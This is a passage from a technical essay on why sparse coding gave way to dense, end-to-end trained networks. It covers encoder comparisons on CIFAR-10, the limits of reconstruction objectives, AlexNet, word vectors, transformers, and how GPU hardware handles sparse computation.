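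A decade after the Stanford experiments, Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, tested random patches again with a better-designed classifier. With 60,000 patches from the training images, a linear classifier reached 86.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. Replacing the patches with random noise lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while replacing them with patches from another set of photographs, ImageNet, lowered it by only 0.4 points in a smaller version of the system. In another test, training all 2,048 atoms on the labels, together with the classifier, changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. The atoms have to look like pieces of photographs, but it hardly matters which pieces. The codes also weren't very sparse, since each position in the image switched on 820 units in the smaller version.

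### The soft threshold as one step of sparse coding

Coates and Ng treated sparse coding and the soft threshold as competing encoders. Denil (2013), in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, showed that the soft threshold is itself a very rough form of sparse coding. He started from the version in which codes can't be negative. Given an input x and a dictionary W whose columns are the atoms, the task is to find the code h that minimises

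½‖x − Wh‖² + λ Σₖ hₖ, with every hₖ ≥ 0

Because of the ½, the threshold will come out as λ and not λ/2, as it did in the earlier one-atom example. One way to solve the problem is the proximal gradient method, the general form of ISTA, which repeats two operations. With a step size of 1, they are:

1. Move the code in the direction that most quickly reduces the reconstruction error, ignoring the penalty. This gives v = h + Wᵀ(x − Wh).
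2. For each entry, find the number u ≥ 0 that minimises ½(u − vₖ)² + λu, which balances staying close to vₖ against the penalty. The slope of this expression is u − vₖ + λ, so the minimum is at u = vₖ − λ, or at zero if vₖ − λ is negative.

Now start with a code of all zeros. The reconstruction Wh is then zero, so the first operation gives v = Wᵀx, the match between the input and each atom. The second operation gives

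h = max(0, Wᵀx − λ)

This is the soft threshold encoder. A layer of ReLU units computes exactly the same thing if its weights are the atoms and every unit has a bias of −λ. Denil shows that a slightly modified triangle encoder has the same form, except that its threshold is the input's average match with all the atoms.

The input x = (1, 0), with atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 0.3, shows what one step leaves out. The input is identical to the first atom, but it also partly matches the second because the atoms overlap. The matches are 1 and 0.6. After one step the code is (0.7, 0.3), as if both atoms were present.

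The reconstruction from that code is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.88, 0.24). The input's second coordinate is 0, so the 0.24 is an error, and it comes entirely from the second atom. A second step corrects this and gives the code (0.52, 0). A third step gives (0.7, 0), which is the exact solution, so further steps leave it unchanged. The first atom now accounts for 0.7 of the input. The remainder, (0.3, 0), has a match of only 0.18 with the second atom, below the threshold of 0.3.

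This is explaining away, which also removed the tomato paste in the soup example, and it is what the one-step code lacks.

Denil also tested whether more steps would help recognition. Encoding CIFAR-10 this way meant solving more than 40 million small problems, one for each patch, and he ran several algorithms on them for between 1 and 100 steps. The one-step codes gave the best classification and the worst reconstruction. With two of the algorithms, many steps gave lower accuracy than one. A classifier can therefore do well with a very inaccurate sparse code. The results don't show that accurate codes are worse, because Denil had chosen the penalty λ to suit one-step codes, and he warns that codes from many steps would probably need a different value.

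### Sparse coding's advantage with few labels

The soft threshold did as well as sparse coding on CIFAR-10, where the classifier had 5,000 labelled images per class. When Coates and Ng gave the classifier far fewer labels, sparse coding did much better than the soft threshold. It also did better on STL-10, which has many unlabelled images but only 100 labelled ones per class in each training set. With atoms from the clustering method, sparse coding scored 59.0 per cent on STL-10 and the soft threshold scored 54.9 per cent.

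Coates and Ng also compared the encoders on Caltech-101, using 30 training images per category. Instead of raw pixels, they encoded SIFT descriptors, which are hand-designed summaries of small image regions. The sparse coding encoder scored 72.6 per cent both with a dictionary trained by sparse coding and with one made of randomly chosen descriptors. The soft threshold scored 67.7 per cent with the trained dictionary and 64.3 per cent with the random one.

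Coates and Ng explain the advantage by saying that prior knowledge matters more when there are few labels. The two-atom example suggests how explaining away could produce this advantage. Suppose a label applies whenever the second atom is present. In the exact code, the second unit is off when the input contains only the first atom, so the classifier can rely on the second unit alone. In the one-step code, the second unit is on even when the input contains only the first atom, so the classifier has to learn to subtract some of the first unit's value. It can learn many such corrections from thousands of labelled images, but it may not from a hundred per class.

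Part of the gap, however, arose because the soft threshold subtracts the same constant for every input, which leaves some inputs with many active units and others with very few. When Coates and Ng adjusted the threshold for each descriptor so that exactly 20 units were active, accuracy on Caltech-101 rose from 67.7 to 70.1 per cent. This closed about half the gap without any competition between atoms. It is some of the best evidence that controlling sparsity can itself help recognition, although it comes from one dataset with few labels.

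Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, also found that sparse coding did better than thresholding when they trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10. Their own method did better still over a wide range of training-set sizes. It uses one variable for whether a unit is on and another for the size of its value, so it can make a code sparse without shrinking the active values as the L1 penalty does. The method won a 2011 competition that provided only 120 labelled images across the ten test classes.

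The advantage of ordinary sparse coding is limited, though. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images for each of 100 classes, sparse coding reached at best 48.7 per cent accuracy in Goodfellow and colleagues' comparison and thresholding at best 49.1, while their own method reached 51.3.

They suspected that explaining away was a major reason why sparse coding made good features. As evidence, they cited Coates and Ng's finding that the atoms of a sparse RBM worked better with a sparse coding encoder than with the RBM's own encoder, which has no competition between units. But in the table above, the same atoms did better still with the soft threshold, which has no competition either (78.3 per cent, compared with 76.7 for sparse coding). So the RBM's encoder must have had some other fault, perhaps its sigmoid function. Explaining away may well be useful when labels are scarce, but the RBM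 results don't show that it is.

### Removing the sparse optimisation

At EPFL, Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit (2011) went further in *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?* by testing plain convolution, which uses neither the optimisation nor the threshold. They knew of no earlier study showing that sparse representations gave better recognition than non-sparse ones. They learned 49 filters of 11 × 11 pixels with a convolutional form of sparse coding and used them in two ways. For plain convolution, they slid each filter over the image and kept all the responses. For sparse inference, they then optimised those responses under an L1 penalty. All later steps were the same for both.

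Plain convolution did at least as well as sparse inference on ordinary images from CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101, whether the filters were learned, hand-designed or random. Accuracy fell sharply as a larger sparsity penalty made the codes sparser.

Rigamonti and colleagues then added two kinds of noise to the CIFAR-10 images. Gaussian noise changes every pixel by a random amount, while their "structured" noise consisted of random lines drawn across the picture. The percentages in brackets show how much of the code was non-zero.

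| Noise | Plain convolution | Best sparse inference | Sparsest codes tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak Gaussian | 69.4% | 68.7% (83% non-zero) | 54.4% (11% non-zero) |
| Strong Gaussian | 60.3% | 63.5% (69% non-zero) | 59.9% (17% non-zero) |
| One line | 48.5% | 47.0% (51% non-zero) | 31.8% (9% non-zero) |
| One to three lines | 35.2% | 33.5% (49% non-zero) | 15.1% (9% non-zero) |

Sparse inference helped only against strong Gaussian noise, and the code that helped most was dense by most standards, with 69 per cent of its entries non-zero. The benefit seems to have come from mild noise removal. Codes that were sparse in the usual sense did slightly worse than plain convolution even against this noise. Sparse inference didn't help with the lines, because it mostly reconstructed them instead of the parts of the image that carried useful information.

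Pooling made the codes dense before they reached the classifier. In the Stanford system, each quarter of an image contains about 180 patch positions. If a unit had an independent 2 per cent chance of being on at each position, it would have a 0.98¹⁸⁰, or about 3 per cent, chance of being off throughout a quarter. Real positions aren't independent, so more units than that would stay off, but Rigamonti and colleagues still found dense features after pooling in all their experiments. This weakens one of the original arguments for sparse coding, that classes are easier to separate in a long, sparse code, because the classifiers in these systems were separating dense vectors.

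The Caltech-101 results conflict with Coates and Ng's finding that sparse inference helps when there are few labels. Rigamonti and colleagues trained on 15 or 30 images per category, and sparse inference still didn't help. However, one system encoded SIFT descriptors and the other encoded pixels, and their later stages differed too. Neither group's experiments show which difference mattered, so the advantage with few labels may depend on the rest of the system.

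### Does the dictionary matter, or the encoder?

The two groups' conclusions seem opposed. Coates and Ng say that the encoder matters and almost any dictionary works. Rigamonti and colleagues say that the encoder need not be sparse, but that sparsity is important when learning the filters.

Some of this disagreement is a difference in wording. Rigamonti and colleagues found that learned filters did better than random ones, but their random filters were noise, which was also the worst dictionary with every encoder in Coates and Ng's CIFAR-10 comparison. The random dictionary that did well in that comparison contained real image patches, which Rigamonti and colleagues didn't try. The "plain convolution" system was also partly non-linear, because it separated positive from negative responses before pooling, which amounts to a soft threshold set at zero. So both groups found that a simple non-linear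 function could usually replace the optimisation, but they disagreed about whether setting the threshold above zero helps.

Dictionary size could explain the rest. Coates and Ng had 1,600 atoms for patches described by 108 numbers, while Rigamonti and colleagues had 49 filters for patches of 121 pixels. Coates and Ng expected learning to matter more in a small dictionary, because a few badly placed atoms would leave large gaps. That is plausible, but neither group tested it directly by comparing random patches with learned filters in a small dictionary.

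The EPFL group did test whether size explains the disagreement about thresholds. Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues (2014), in *On the Relevance of Sparsity for Image Classification*, ran Coates and Ng's code with different filters and different ways of dividing up the image. These are their results for grayscale images:

| Filters | Arrangement | Accuracy with no threshold | Accuracy with the best threshold above zero |
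| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 filters, 6 × 6 pixels | Overlapping patches | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| 900 filters, 6 × 6 pixels | Separate patches | 46.9% | 46.8% |
| 25 filters, 11 × 11 pixels | Overlapping patches | 54.4% | 53.3% |
| 400 filters, 7 × 7 pixels | Convolution | 56.8% | 56.8% |

With overlapping patches, a threshold helps when there are 900 filters but not when there are 25. The dictionary-size explanation predicts this, although the size of the filters changes too. Dictionary size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the second row has the same 900 filters as the first, and the threshold doesn't help there, where the patches don't overlap. It doesn't help with 400 convolutional filters either, even though that is about eight times the number of pixels in a patch.

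Rigamonti and colleagues conclude that thresholding helps when the features are redundant. With overlapping 6 × 6 patches, most pixels belong to 36 patches, so the system describes the same part of the image many times, and a threshold can discard the weaker descriptions. But when they used only 500 training images per class, a threshold raised accuracy from 32.5 to 35.8 per cent even with patches that did not overlap. This supports Coates and Ng's view that sparsity is more useful when labels are scarce.

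Redundancy can't be the full explanation either. If the encoder only multiplies and thresholds, sliding a filter across an image does almost the same calculation as applying it to every overlapping patch. One remaining difference is that Coates and Ng's system adjusts the brightness and contrast of each patch separately. This could also affect whether a threshold helps, and the experiments don't rule it out.

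### When the dictionary matters more

Current sparse autoencoders involve the same trade-off between a fast encoder and an exact one. They compute each code in a single pass, which avoids a new optimisation for every input but loses some precision, as *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains. The standard encoder can therefore miss a better sparse code, according to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026).

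When the aim is to recover a model's features, however, the dictionary seems to be the bigger problem. In controlled experiments, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) kept a sparse autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA, an accelerated method for exact sparse coding. This didn't meaningfully improve feature recovery, because many of the dictionary's atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

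That is nearly the reverse of Coates and Ng's result, probably because the purposes differ. A classifier can combine thousands of arbitrary reference points into a good decision, so random patches are enough, but someone who wants to read off what a model represents needs the individual atoms to be right. Better encoders may still help with some tasks. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) cites work on Pythia-160M, a small language model, in which iterative encoders made the codes more selective when tested with probes and generally more effective for changing the model's behaviour.

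## Why did end-to-end training displace sparse feature learning?

The sparse systems of 2006 to 2011 learned their features by reconstruction, one layer at a time, and used labels only afterwards. In 2011 and 2012, several groups found that they could skip the reconstruction stage if they had enough labelled data. They started every layer from random weights and trained them all together on the task, an approach called end-to-end training.

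Both methods adjust each unit by following a slope, but the slopes measure different things. Suppose a network has a code h and its output is y = Σₖ uₖhₖ, where uₖ is the weight of unit k in the output. If the correct answer is t and the error is ½(y − t)², the slope of the error with respect to hₖ is

(y − t)uₖ

Backpropagation passes this slope down to the filter that produces hₖ, so the filter changes only in ways that affect the answer. For the reconstruction error ½‖x − Wh‖², the slope is

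−wₖ · (x − Wh)

where wₖ is the unit's atom. This adds up the remaining error over all the pixels the atom covers, whether or not those pixels have anything to do with the task.

### The wall and the ball

Suppose every image has 100 pixels. Ninety-nine show a wall, which is either light (all +1) or dark (all −1), and one shows a ball, which is white (+3) or black (−3). All four combinations are equally common. Each image is encoded as a single bit, and the task is to name the ball's colour.

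If the bit records the wall, the model reconstructs 99 pixels correctly, and its best prediction for the ball is 0, which gives an error of 3² = 9. If the bit records the ball, the error is 99. Training for reconstruction therefore makes the bit record the wall, and a classifier that uses this code does no better than chance. If the model is trained on the labels instead, the bit records the ball and the classifier makes no mistakes.

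An L1 penalty makes this worse. With one unit-length atom for the wall and another for the ball, the matches are about 9.9 and 3. A soft threshold of 4 reduces them to 5.9 and 0, so the ball disappears first.

The textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, describes an autoencoder trained on pictures of a robot's surroundings. Its reconstructions left out a ping-pong ball, although the robot's task depended on it. The same robot could handle baseballs, which cover more pixels.

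Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured the effect on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. They used principal component analysis to rank directions in pixel space by variance. A network given only the top directions, which account for 90 per cent of the variance, classified 45 per cent of test images correctly, while one given only the bottom directions, which account for 20 per cent, classified 55 per cent correctly. Autoencoders learn the top directions first because those reduce reconstruction error the most.

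As the wall example suggests, reconstruction and classification needed much the same directions when images had no background. Reconstruction error was also a poor predictor of a code's usefulness. On ten ImageNet categories, models with the same reconstruction error ranged in accuracy from 50 to almost 90 per cent. Balestriero and LeCun studied ordinary autoencoders, but the sparse coding objective contains the same reconstruction term.

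Whitening, which Coates and colleagues applied to their patches, reduces the problem by giving every direction the same variance. The wall then has no advantage over the ball, but whitening doesn't favor the ball either, and a photograph contains many more details than any one task needs.

Learning to reconstruct inputs can still help with other tasks. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville give the example of a model that generates images of cars and motorcycles. It must represent wheels in some way, and the number of wheels helps distinguish the two. But they add that nobody can reliably predict which tasks will benefit. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) accept that pretraining may extract a lot of irrelevant structure, but consider this acceptable when computation is cheap and labels are expensive. By 2012, however, some datasets already had over a million labels.

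### Training deep networks from random weights

Reconstruction had also given deep networks a good starting point. Training from random weights often went badly, and Glorot and Bengio were still trying to explain why in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010). Squashing functions such as the sigmoid were part of the problem. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of each unit it passes through. A sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so five layers of sigmoids shrink the signal to at most 0.25⁵, about a thousandth, unless large weights compensate. A ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 whenever it is active.

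Large networks could also be trained without better units. In 2011, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, trained large convolutional networks from random weights and still used tanh. They relied on graphics processors (GPUs), which ran their code 10 to 60 times faster than an ordinary processor, and on randomly shifted copies of the training images. Their error rate on NORB, the set of toy photographs, was 2.53 per cent, down from the previous best of 2.87. On handwritten digits it was 0.35 per cent, where the best earlier convolutional network had 0.40.

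The result on CIFAR-10 was less decisive. Cireşan and colleagues reached 80.5 per cent accuracy, between the best results of the two Stanford clustering studies. The shifted images cut one network's error from 28.9 to 20.3 per cent, a far larger difference than the gaps between these systems. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that their networks needed no unsupervised pretraining, "provided there is a labeled dataset of sufficient size".

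### Rectifier networks

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, compared ReLU and tanh networks with and without unsupervised pretraining. The networks had two or three hidden layers and no convolution, which helps explain why they got about half of CIFAR-10 wrong. These are the error rates:

| Network | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Distorted characters | NORB (cluttered) |
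| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanh, pretrained | 1.16% | 50.79% | 35.89% | 17.66% |
| Tanh, random start | 1.57% | 52.62% | 36.46% | 19.29% |
| ReLU, pretrained | 1.20% | 49.96% | 32.86% | 16.46% |
| ReLU, random start | 1.43% | 50.86% | 32.64% | 16.40% |

Pretraining improved the tanh networks on every dataset. It made almost no difference to the ReLU networks on the character dataset and NORB, and helped them a little on the other two. On three of the four datasets, a randomly initialized ReLU network did about as well as, or better than, a pretrained tanh network.

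Pretraining still helped a lot when there were few labels. On NORB, its benefit to ReLU networks shrank as Glorot and colleagues added labels, and disappeared when they used the whole labelled set. They also trained networks to predict star ratings from restaurant reviews, with 10,000 labelled reviews and 300,000 unlabelled ones. The typical error was 0.75 stars with pretraining and at least 0.83 without it. Coates and Ng had already found that sparse coding helped more when there were fewer labels.

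Glorot and colleagues presented sparsity as an advantage of ReLU, which can output exact zeros, and added an L1 penalty on the activations to get more of them. Between 68 and 83 per cent of the hidden activations were zero, depending on the dataset. They expected sparse codes to separate the causes of variation in the data, because a small change in the input would leave most of the code unchanged.

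Their evidence that sparsity improved accuracy was weaker. They trained 200 ReLU networks on handwritten digits with sparsity penalties of different strengths. Error rates were similar for networks with 70 to almost 85 per cent of their activations at zero, and rose beyond that.

"Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks" found some support for exact zeros by comparing ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of ReLU that never outputs an exact zero. On NORB, the error fell from 17.68 to 16.40 per cent as the softplus curve was sharpened until it became a ReLU. The paper suggests that zeros make training easier by assigning credit and blame to fewer units. But sharpening the curve also changes the slopes of active units, so the zeros may not fully explain the improvement.

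### ImageNet 2012

The 2012 ImageNet contest convinced most computer-vision researchers of the merits of end-to-end training. It had about 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories, and counted an answer as wrong if the correct category wasn't among a system's five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the winning entry, a network now known as AlexNet, with eight layers of weights and 60 million parameters. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

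The runner-up used hand-designed features, but Krizhevsky and colleagues also compared their system with sparse coding. The best entry in the 2010 contest, which averaged the predictions of six sparse coding models, had an error rate of 28.2 per cent. Their system had an error rate of 17.0 per cent on the same test images. This is good evidence that the new system as a whole was better, but little evidence about the effect of sparsity, because the systems also differed in depth, size and how they learned their features.

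The 15.3 per cent figure did involve some pretraining, but with labels. It comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained to classify the full ImageNet collection of 15 million labelled images. Averaging the predictions of only the other five gave 16.4 per cent, and a single network had 18.2 per cent.

Krizhevsky and colleagues say they left out unsupervised pretraining to simplify their experiments, "even though we expect that it will help". They thought it would be especially useful if networks grew much larger without a matching increase in labelled data. Their network won without unsupervised pretraining, but they didn't test whether pretraining would have improved it.

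Other techniques replaced pretraining as a way to prevent overfitting, which is when a network fits its training images but does badly on new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on shifted and mirrored crops, which multiplied the number of training images by 2,048, although many were nearly alike. They also used dropout, which sets each unit in certain layers to zero with probability one half at every training step. Dropout doesn't produce a sparse code in the usual sense, because the zeros are random and it is turned off after training.

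"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012), the AlexNet paper, gives training speed as the reason for using ReLU. In one test, a ReLU network reached the same training error on CIFAR-10 six times faster than a tanh network. The paper doesn't mention sparse activations as a reason to use ReLU.

The first layer nevertheless learned oriented edges and patches of colour, much like the atoms that sparse coding finds in photographs. In the last hidden layer, images with similar codes often showed the same kind of object in quite different poses. Krizhevsky and colleagues contrast this with autoencoders trained on raw pixels, which tend to match images with similar patterns of edges even when the objects are unrelated.

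### Why researchers abandoned pretraining

In 2016, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville wrote that unsupervised pretraining had been "largely abandoned" outside language processing. They explained that supervised networks with dropout or batch normalisation (which rescales activations during training) outperformed pretraining even on medium-sized datasets, with around 5,000 labelled examples per class. Bayesian methods outperformed it on some extremely small datasets, which left it with a fairly narrow range of uses.

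Training in two stages was also hard to tune. When training on both objectives at once, researchers can balance them with a single number, but pretraining has many settings, none of which reliably strengthens or weakens its influence. Researchers couldn't tell whether they had chosen the first stage's settings well until they finished the second stage. The benefits also varied by task. In a study of chemical activity that the textbook cites, pretraining was slightly harmful on average but helped significantly on many tasks.

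In a review for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) similarly say that pretraining turned out to be necessary only for small datasets, and that ReLU made it possible to train deep supervised networks without pretraining. They credit the ImageNet result to GPUs, ReLU, dropout and artificially varied training images.

The date of the move from unsupervised to supervised training is disputed. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* argues that the move was no longer new by 2005. Even if that is right, the change reached most of computer vision only after 2012.

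These explanations are mostly about training methods, and none includes a result showing that sparse codes had failed. Researchers dropped three parts of the older approach for different reasons. They rejected layer-by-layer reconstruction because, with enough labels, networks did as well or better without it. They rejected exact sparse inference because it was slow and, as the 2011 encoder comparisons had shown, rarely improved recognition. They stopped requiring sparsity without ever rejecting it. AlexNet had no penalty on its activations, but its ReLU units could output zeros. It also had a mild form of competition, dividing each unit's output by a measure of its neighbours' activity, which lowered the five-guess error by 1.2 percentage points.

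Some researchers continued to work on sparse features. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) kept only the k largest activations for each input and set the rest to zero, which avoids the slow optimisation. They reported better classification on handwritten digits and NORB than with several other methods, including dropout. By then, however, the most prominent results came from much larger datasets.

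### From word counts to word vectors

Language processing also moved from sparse to dense codes, but unsupervised training remained useful there throughout. A traditional representation of a document has one unit for each word in the vocabulary and records which words occur. In the restaurant review experiment by Glorot and colleagues, the average review used about 30 of the 5,000 words in the vocabulary, or 0.6 per cent.

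With one-hot codes, "Tuesday" is exactly as far from "Wednesday" as from "Norway". Older language models, which counted short sequences of words, had the same weakness. They treated each word as a separate symbol, so they couldn't apply what they learned from a phrase containing "Tuesday" to the same phrase with "Wednesday". There were also far too many sequences to count, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences, most of which never occur in any collection of text.

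Neural language models learn a dense vector for each word while they learn to predict the next word. Suppose each vector has two entries, with (0.9, 0.2) for Tuesday, (0.8, 0.3) for Wednesday and (0.1, 0.9) for Norway. If training on sentences about Tuesday leads the model to subtract the second entry from the first, it gets 0.7 for Tuesday, 0.5 for Wednesday and −0.8 for Norway. It therefore treats Wednesday much like Tuesday, even if Wednesday never appeared in that kind of sentence during training.

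Two methods made such vectors standard. Word2vec, from 2013, learns them by predicting which words occur near each other. GloVe, from 2014, starts with a table of counts, where Xᵢⱼ is how often word j occurs near word i, and looks for vectors v and v′ and constants b and b′ such that

vᵢ · v′ⱼ + bᵢ + b′ⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

for the pairs that occur. This turns a huge table, most of it zeros, into a few hundred numbers per word. According to *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, researchers typically used the vectors as the first layer of a network and trained the rest on their own task, which added two to three percentage points on most tasks with limited data.

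### What density bought

The most obvious advantage of dense vectors over one-hot codes was that they could represent related items similarly, but sparse codes could do this too. For example, a sparse code could have a "weekday" unit that is active for both Tuesday and Wednesday. Researchers needed a code in which related items overlap, and training dense vectors by backpropagation was an easy way to get one.

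Dense codes had a clearer advantage in compactness. Suppose a layer of 1,000 units takes ten words as input from a vocabulary of 50,000. With one-hot codes, it needs 10 × 50,000 × 1,000 = 500 million weights. With vectors of 300 numbers, it needs 3 million, plus 15 million for a table of word vectors that all ten positions share. The saving comes from the shorter codes, but a short code has to use most of its units to hold as much information as a long sparse one, so in practice compact codes tend to be dense.

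Dense codes are also easier to optimise than very sparse ones, because a unit that is inactive for an input usually gets no training signal from it. When Makhzani and Frey allowed only 15 active units per digit from the start, some units were selected early and kept being selected, while others were never active and so never improved. They fixed this by starting with 100 active units and gradually reducing the number over the first half of training. Glorot and colleagues had no such trouble with codes that were about 70 per cent zeros, so this is an argument only against extreme sparsity.

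### The return of unsupervised training

Word2vec and GloVe give a word the same vector in every sentence, so "bank" has one vector for both rivers and money. Transformers compute a new vector for each word in its context. In each layer, an operation called attention measures how well the word matches the other words in the text, turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average vectors computed from those words. An average of dense vectors is normally dense, and standard transformers have no penalty that pushes the vectors passed between layers towards zero, although some units inside the layers can still be sparse.

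Language transformers learn by predicting missing or upcoming words, which is called self-supervised learning because the text itself provides the answers. In 2015, LeCun and colleagues wrote that the successes of supervised learning had overshadowed unsupervised learning, but they expected unsupervised learning to become far more important in the longer term. This soon proved right for language. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton say that pretraining now matters much less for making deep networks trainable, but has proved very important for generalisation because it lets very large models learn from unlabelled data.

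Unlike the older method, self-supervised training usually trains all the layers together on one objective. It also removes one of the original reasons for sparse codes, which was to stop an autoencoder from simply copying its input. A model can't copy a word that has been hidden from it, so it has to learn something about language even if its code is dense and has no explicit limit on information.

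Images were harder, because a model that fills in missing pixels can still use much of its capacity on background such as walls. Balestriero and LeCun report that masked autoencoders, which reconstruct hidden parts of an image, reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet when researchers trained only a classifier on top, but 84 per cent when they fine-tuned the whole network on labels. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that hiding parts of an image can make learning to reconstruct it more useful for recognition, but adding Gaussian noise to the pixels can't.

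Other methods don't use reconstruction. They train a network to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same picture, such as different crops, and add a term to the objective that stops the network from giving every picture the same code. Like the earlier sparsity penalty, this term prevents a trivial solution, but it doesn't require any values in the code to be zero. Some recent self-supervised models enforce sparse codes, but most leave them dense.

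## What part did hardware play, and how sparse did networks remain?

Many people think sparse codes declined because they didn't suit the hardware. GPUs multiply dense matrices very fast but can't easily exploit zeros, and *Path Dependencies in Compute* says these chips bias researchers towards dense networks. Some also believe that sparsity then disappeared. Graham writes that the field has largely forgotten the importance of sparsity because massive computing power overshadowed it.

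Hardware accounts for little of what happened in 2011 and 2012, although the hardware explanation describes the chips correctly. Sparsity also persisted. In transformers that use ReLU, often more than 90 per cent of the units in the widest layers are zero for any one input.

### Why GPUs favour dense matrices

Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications but involves only two million input numbers, so each number is used in 1,000 multiplications. A GPU copies a block of each matrix into fast memory next to its arithmetic units and uses each number many times before fetching the next block. This keeps the arithmetic units busy, even though fetching a number from main memory takes far longer than multiplying it.

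Now suppose that 90 per cent of the first matrix consists of zeros in scattered positions. An ordinary GPU program still multiplies by the zeros, so it saves nothing. To skip them, it needs a list of the non-zero values and their positions. If a value and a position each take 16 bits, storing the positions doubles the size of the list, to a fifth of the original matrix. The program must also use each position to look up the matching row of the second matrix, and each number in that matrix now takes part in only about 100 multiplications. The arithmetic units therefore spend more of their time waiting for data. *SparseRT* (2020) notes that memory rather than arithmetic typically limits the speed of sparse kernels, the low-level GPU programs that carry out these operations.

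Sparsity also divides work unevenly between GPU threads. Threads run in groups that carry out the same instruction together, so a thread with 50 non-zeros may have to wait for a neighbour with 150. In the sparse language models that Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues trained for *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), the input that activated the most units in a layer often activated more than ten times as many as the average input.

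Early software was also poorly suited to sparse neural networks. According to *Sparse GPU Kernels for Deep Learning* (2020), existing kernels were designed mainly for scientific computing, where matrices are more than 99 per cent zeros, and were slower than dense multiplication at the sparsity levels found in neural networks. *Balanced Sparsity for Efficient DNN Inference on GPU* (2018) found that NVIDIA's sparse library was faster than dense multiplication only above about 91 per cent zeros. The rectifier networks of Glorot and colleagues, with 68 to 83 per cent zeros, were below that threshold.

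### What 90 per cent zeros are worth

Even a perfect sparse kernel wouldn't make a language model with 90 per cent zeros ten times faster. Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward block, which expands a vector into thousands of hidden units and then shrinks it. In most current language models, this block has three weight matrices of equal size. The first, called the gate, and the second each produce one number per hidden unit. The block multiplies each unit's two numbers together, and the third matrix turns the results back into a shorter vector.

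If a unit's gate value is zero, the model can skip that unit's share of the second and third matrices. But it has to compute the whole gate to find out which values are zero. If each matrix costs 1 and a fraction s of the gate values are zero, the number of operations falls by a factor of

3 / (1 + 2(1 − s))

At 90 per cent zeros, the block needs 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 units of computation instead of 3, which is 2.5 times fewer operations. Greater sparsity can't raise this factor above 3.

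Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) used this calculation in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating* and also timed the result. In a model with 5.8 billion parameters, 90 per cent zeros made the feed-forward blocks 2.06 times faster on a GPU. The rest of the model does not speed up, so if these blocks take two-thirds of the running time, the whole model runs only about 1.5 times faster. On an ordinary processor, they measured a speedup of 1.53 times for the whole model.

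Those timings are for generating one text at a time. A busy server handles many texts together, and a unit that is off for one may be on for another. If each unit were off 90 per cent of the time, independently for each text, only about 19 per cent of units (0.9¹⁶) would be off for all 16 texts in a batch. The server would have to load the weights of the other 81 per cent.

### The hardware lottery

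In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She argues that these lotteries can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures. An article in Computer Architecture Today applies the argument to the sparse, event-driven computation found in brains, and raises the concern that researchers may overlook ideas that don't reduce to large matrix multiplications.

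This worry, though reasonable, doesn't fit the decline of sparse coding very well. Hooker's own cases include capsule networks and pruning, which removes weights from a network, but not sparse coding. In the 2011 comparisons, simpler encoders usually gave about the same image-recognition accuracy as sparse coding, and running sparse coding faster would not have changed those scores. Speed had an indirect effect, since the faster encoder let Coates and Ng use a larger dictionary.

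Exact sparse coding was slow because it required repeated optimisation, not because its codes contained many zeros. Each iteration of a method such as ISTA mostly involves multiplying by dense matrices, which GPUs do well, so GPUs could speed up sparse feature learning too. *Path Dependencies in Compute* points out that the YouTube experiment of Le and colleagues used 16,000 processor cores, while a paper a year later did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

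*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) rejects Hooker's account. It agrees, though, that hardware affects which operations are efficient, and attributes most of the differences between deep networks and brains to that effect. Hardware probably mattered more after 2012 than before. GPUs helped end-to-end training win, as the ImageNet contest showed. They also ran no faster when activations were zero, so designers had little reason to preserve the zeros.

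### Zeros in a fixed pattern

Chip makers have tried to make sparse networks run faster by restricting where the zeros can go. Since its Ampere generation, which includes the A100, NVIDIA has supported a pattern called 2:4, in which at most two of every four neighbouring values are non-zero. The chip stores the two values and a two-bit position for each. Every group then takes the same amount of work, so no unit sits idle, and in theory multiplication is twice as fast.

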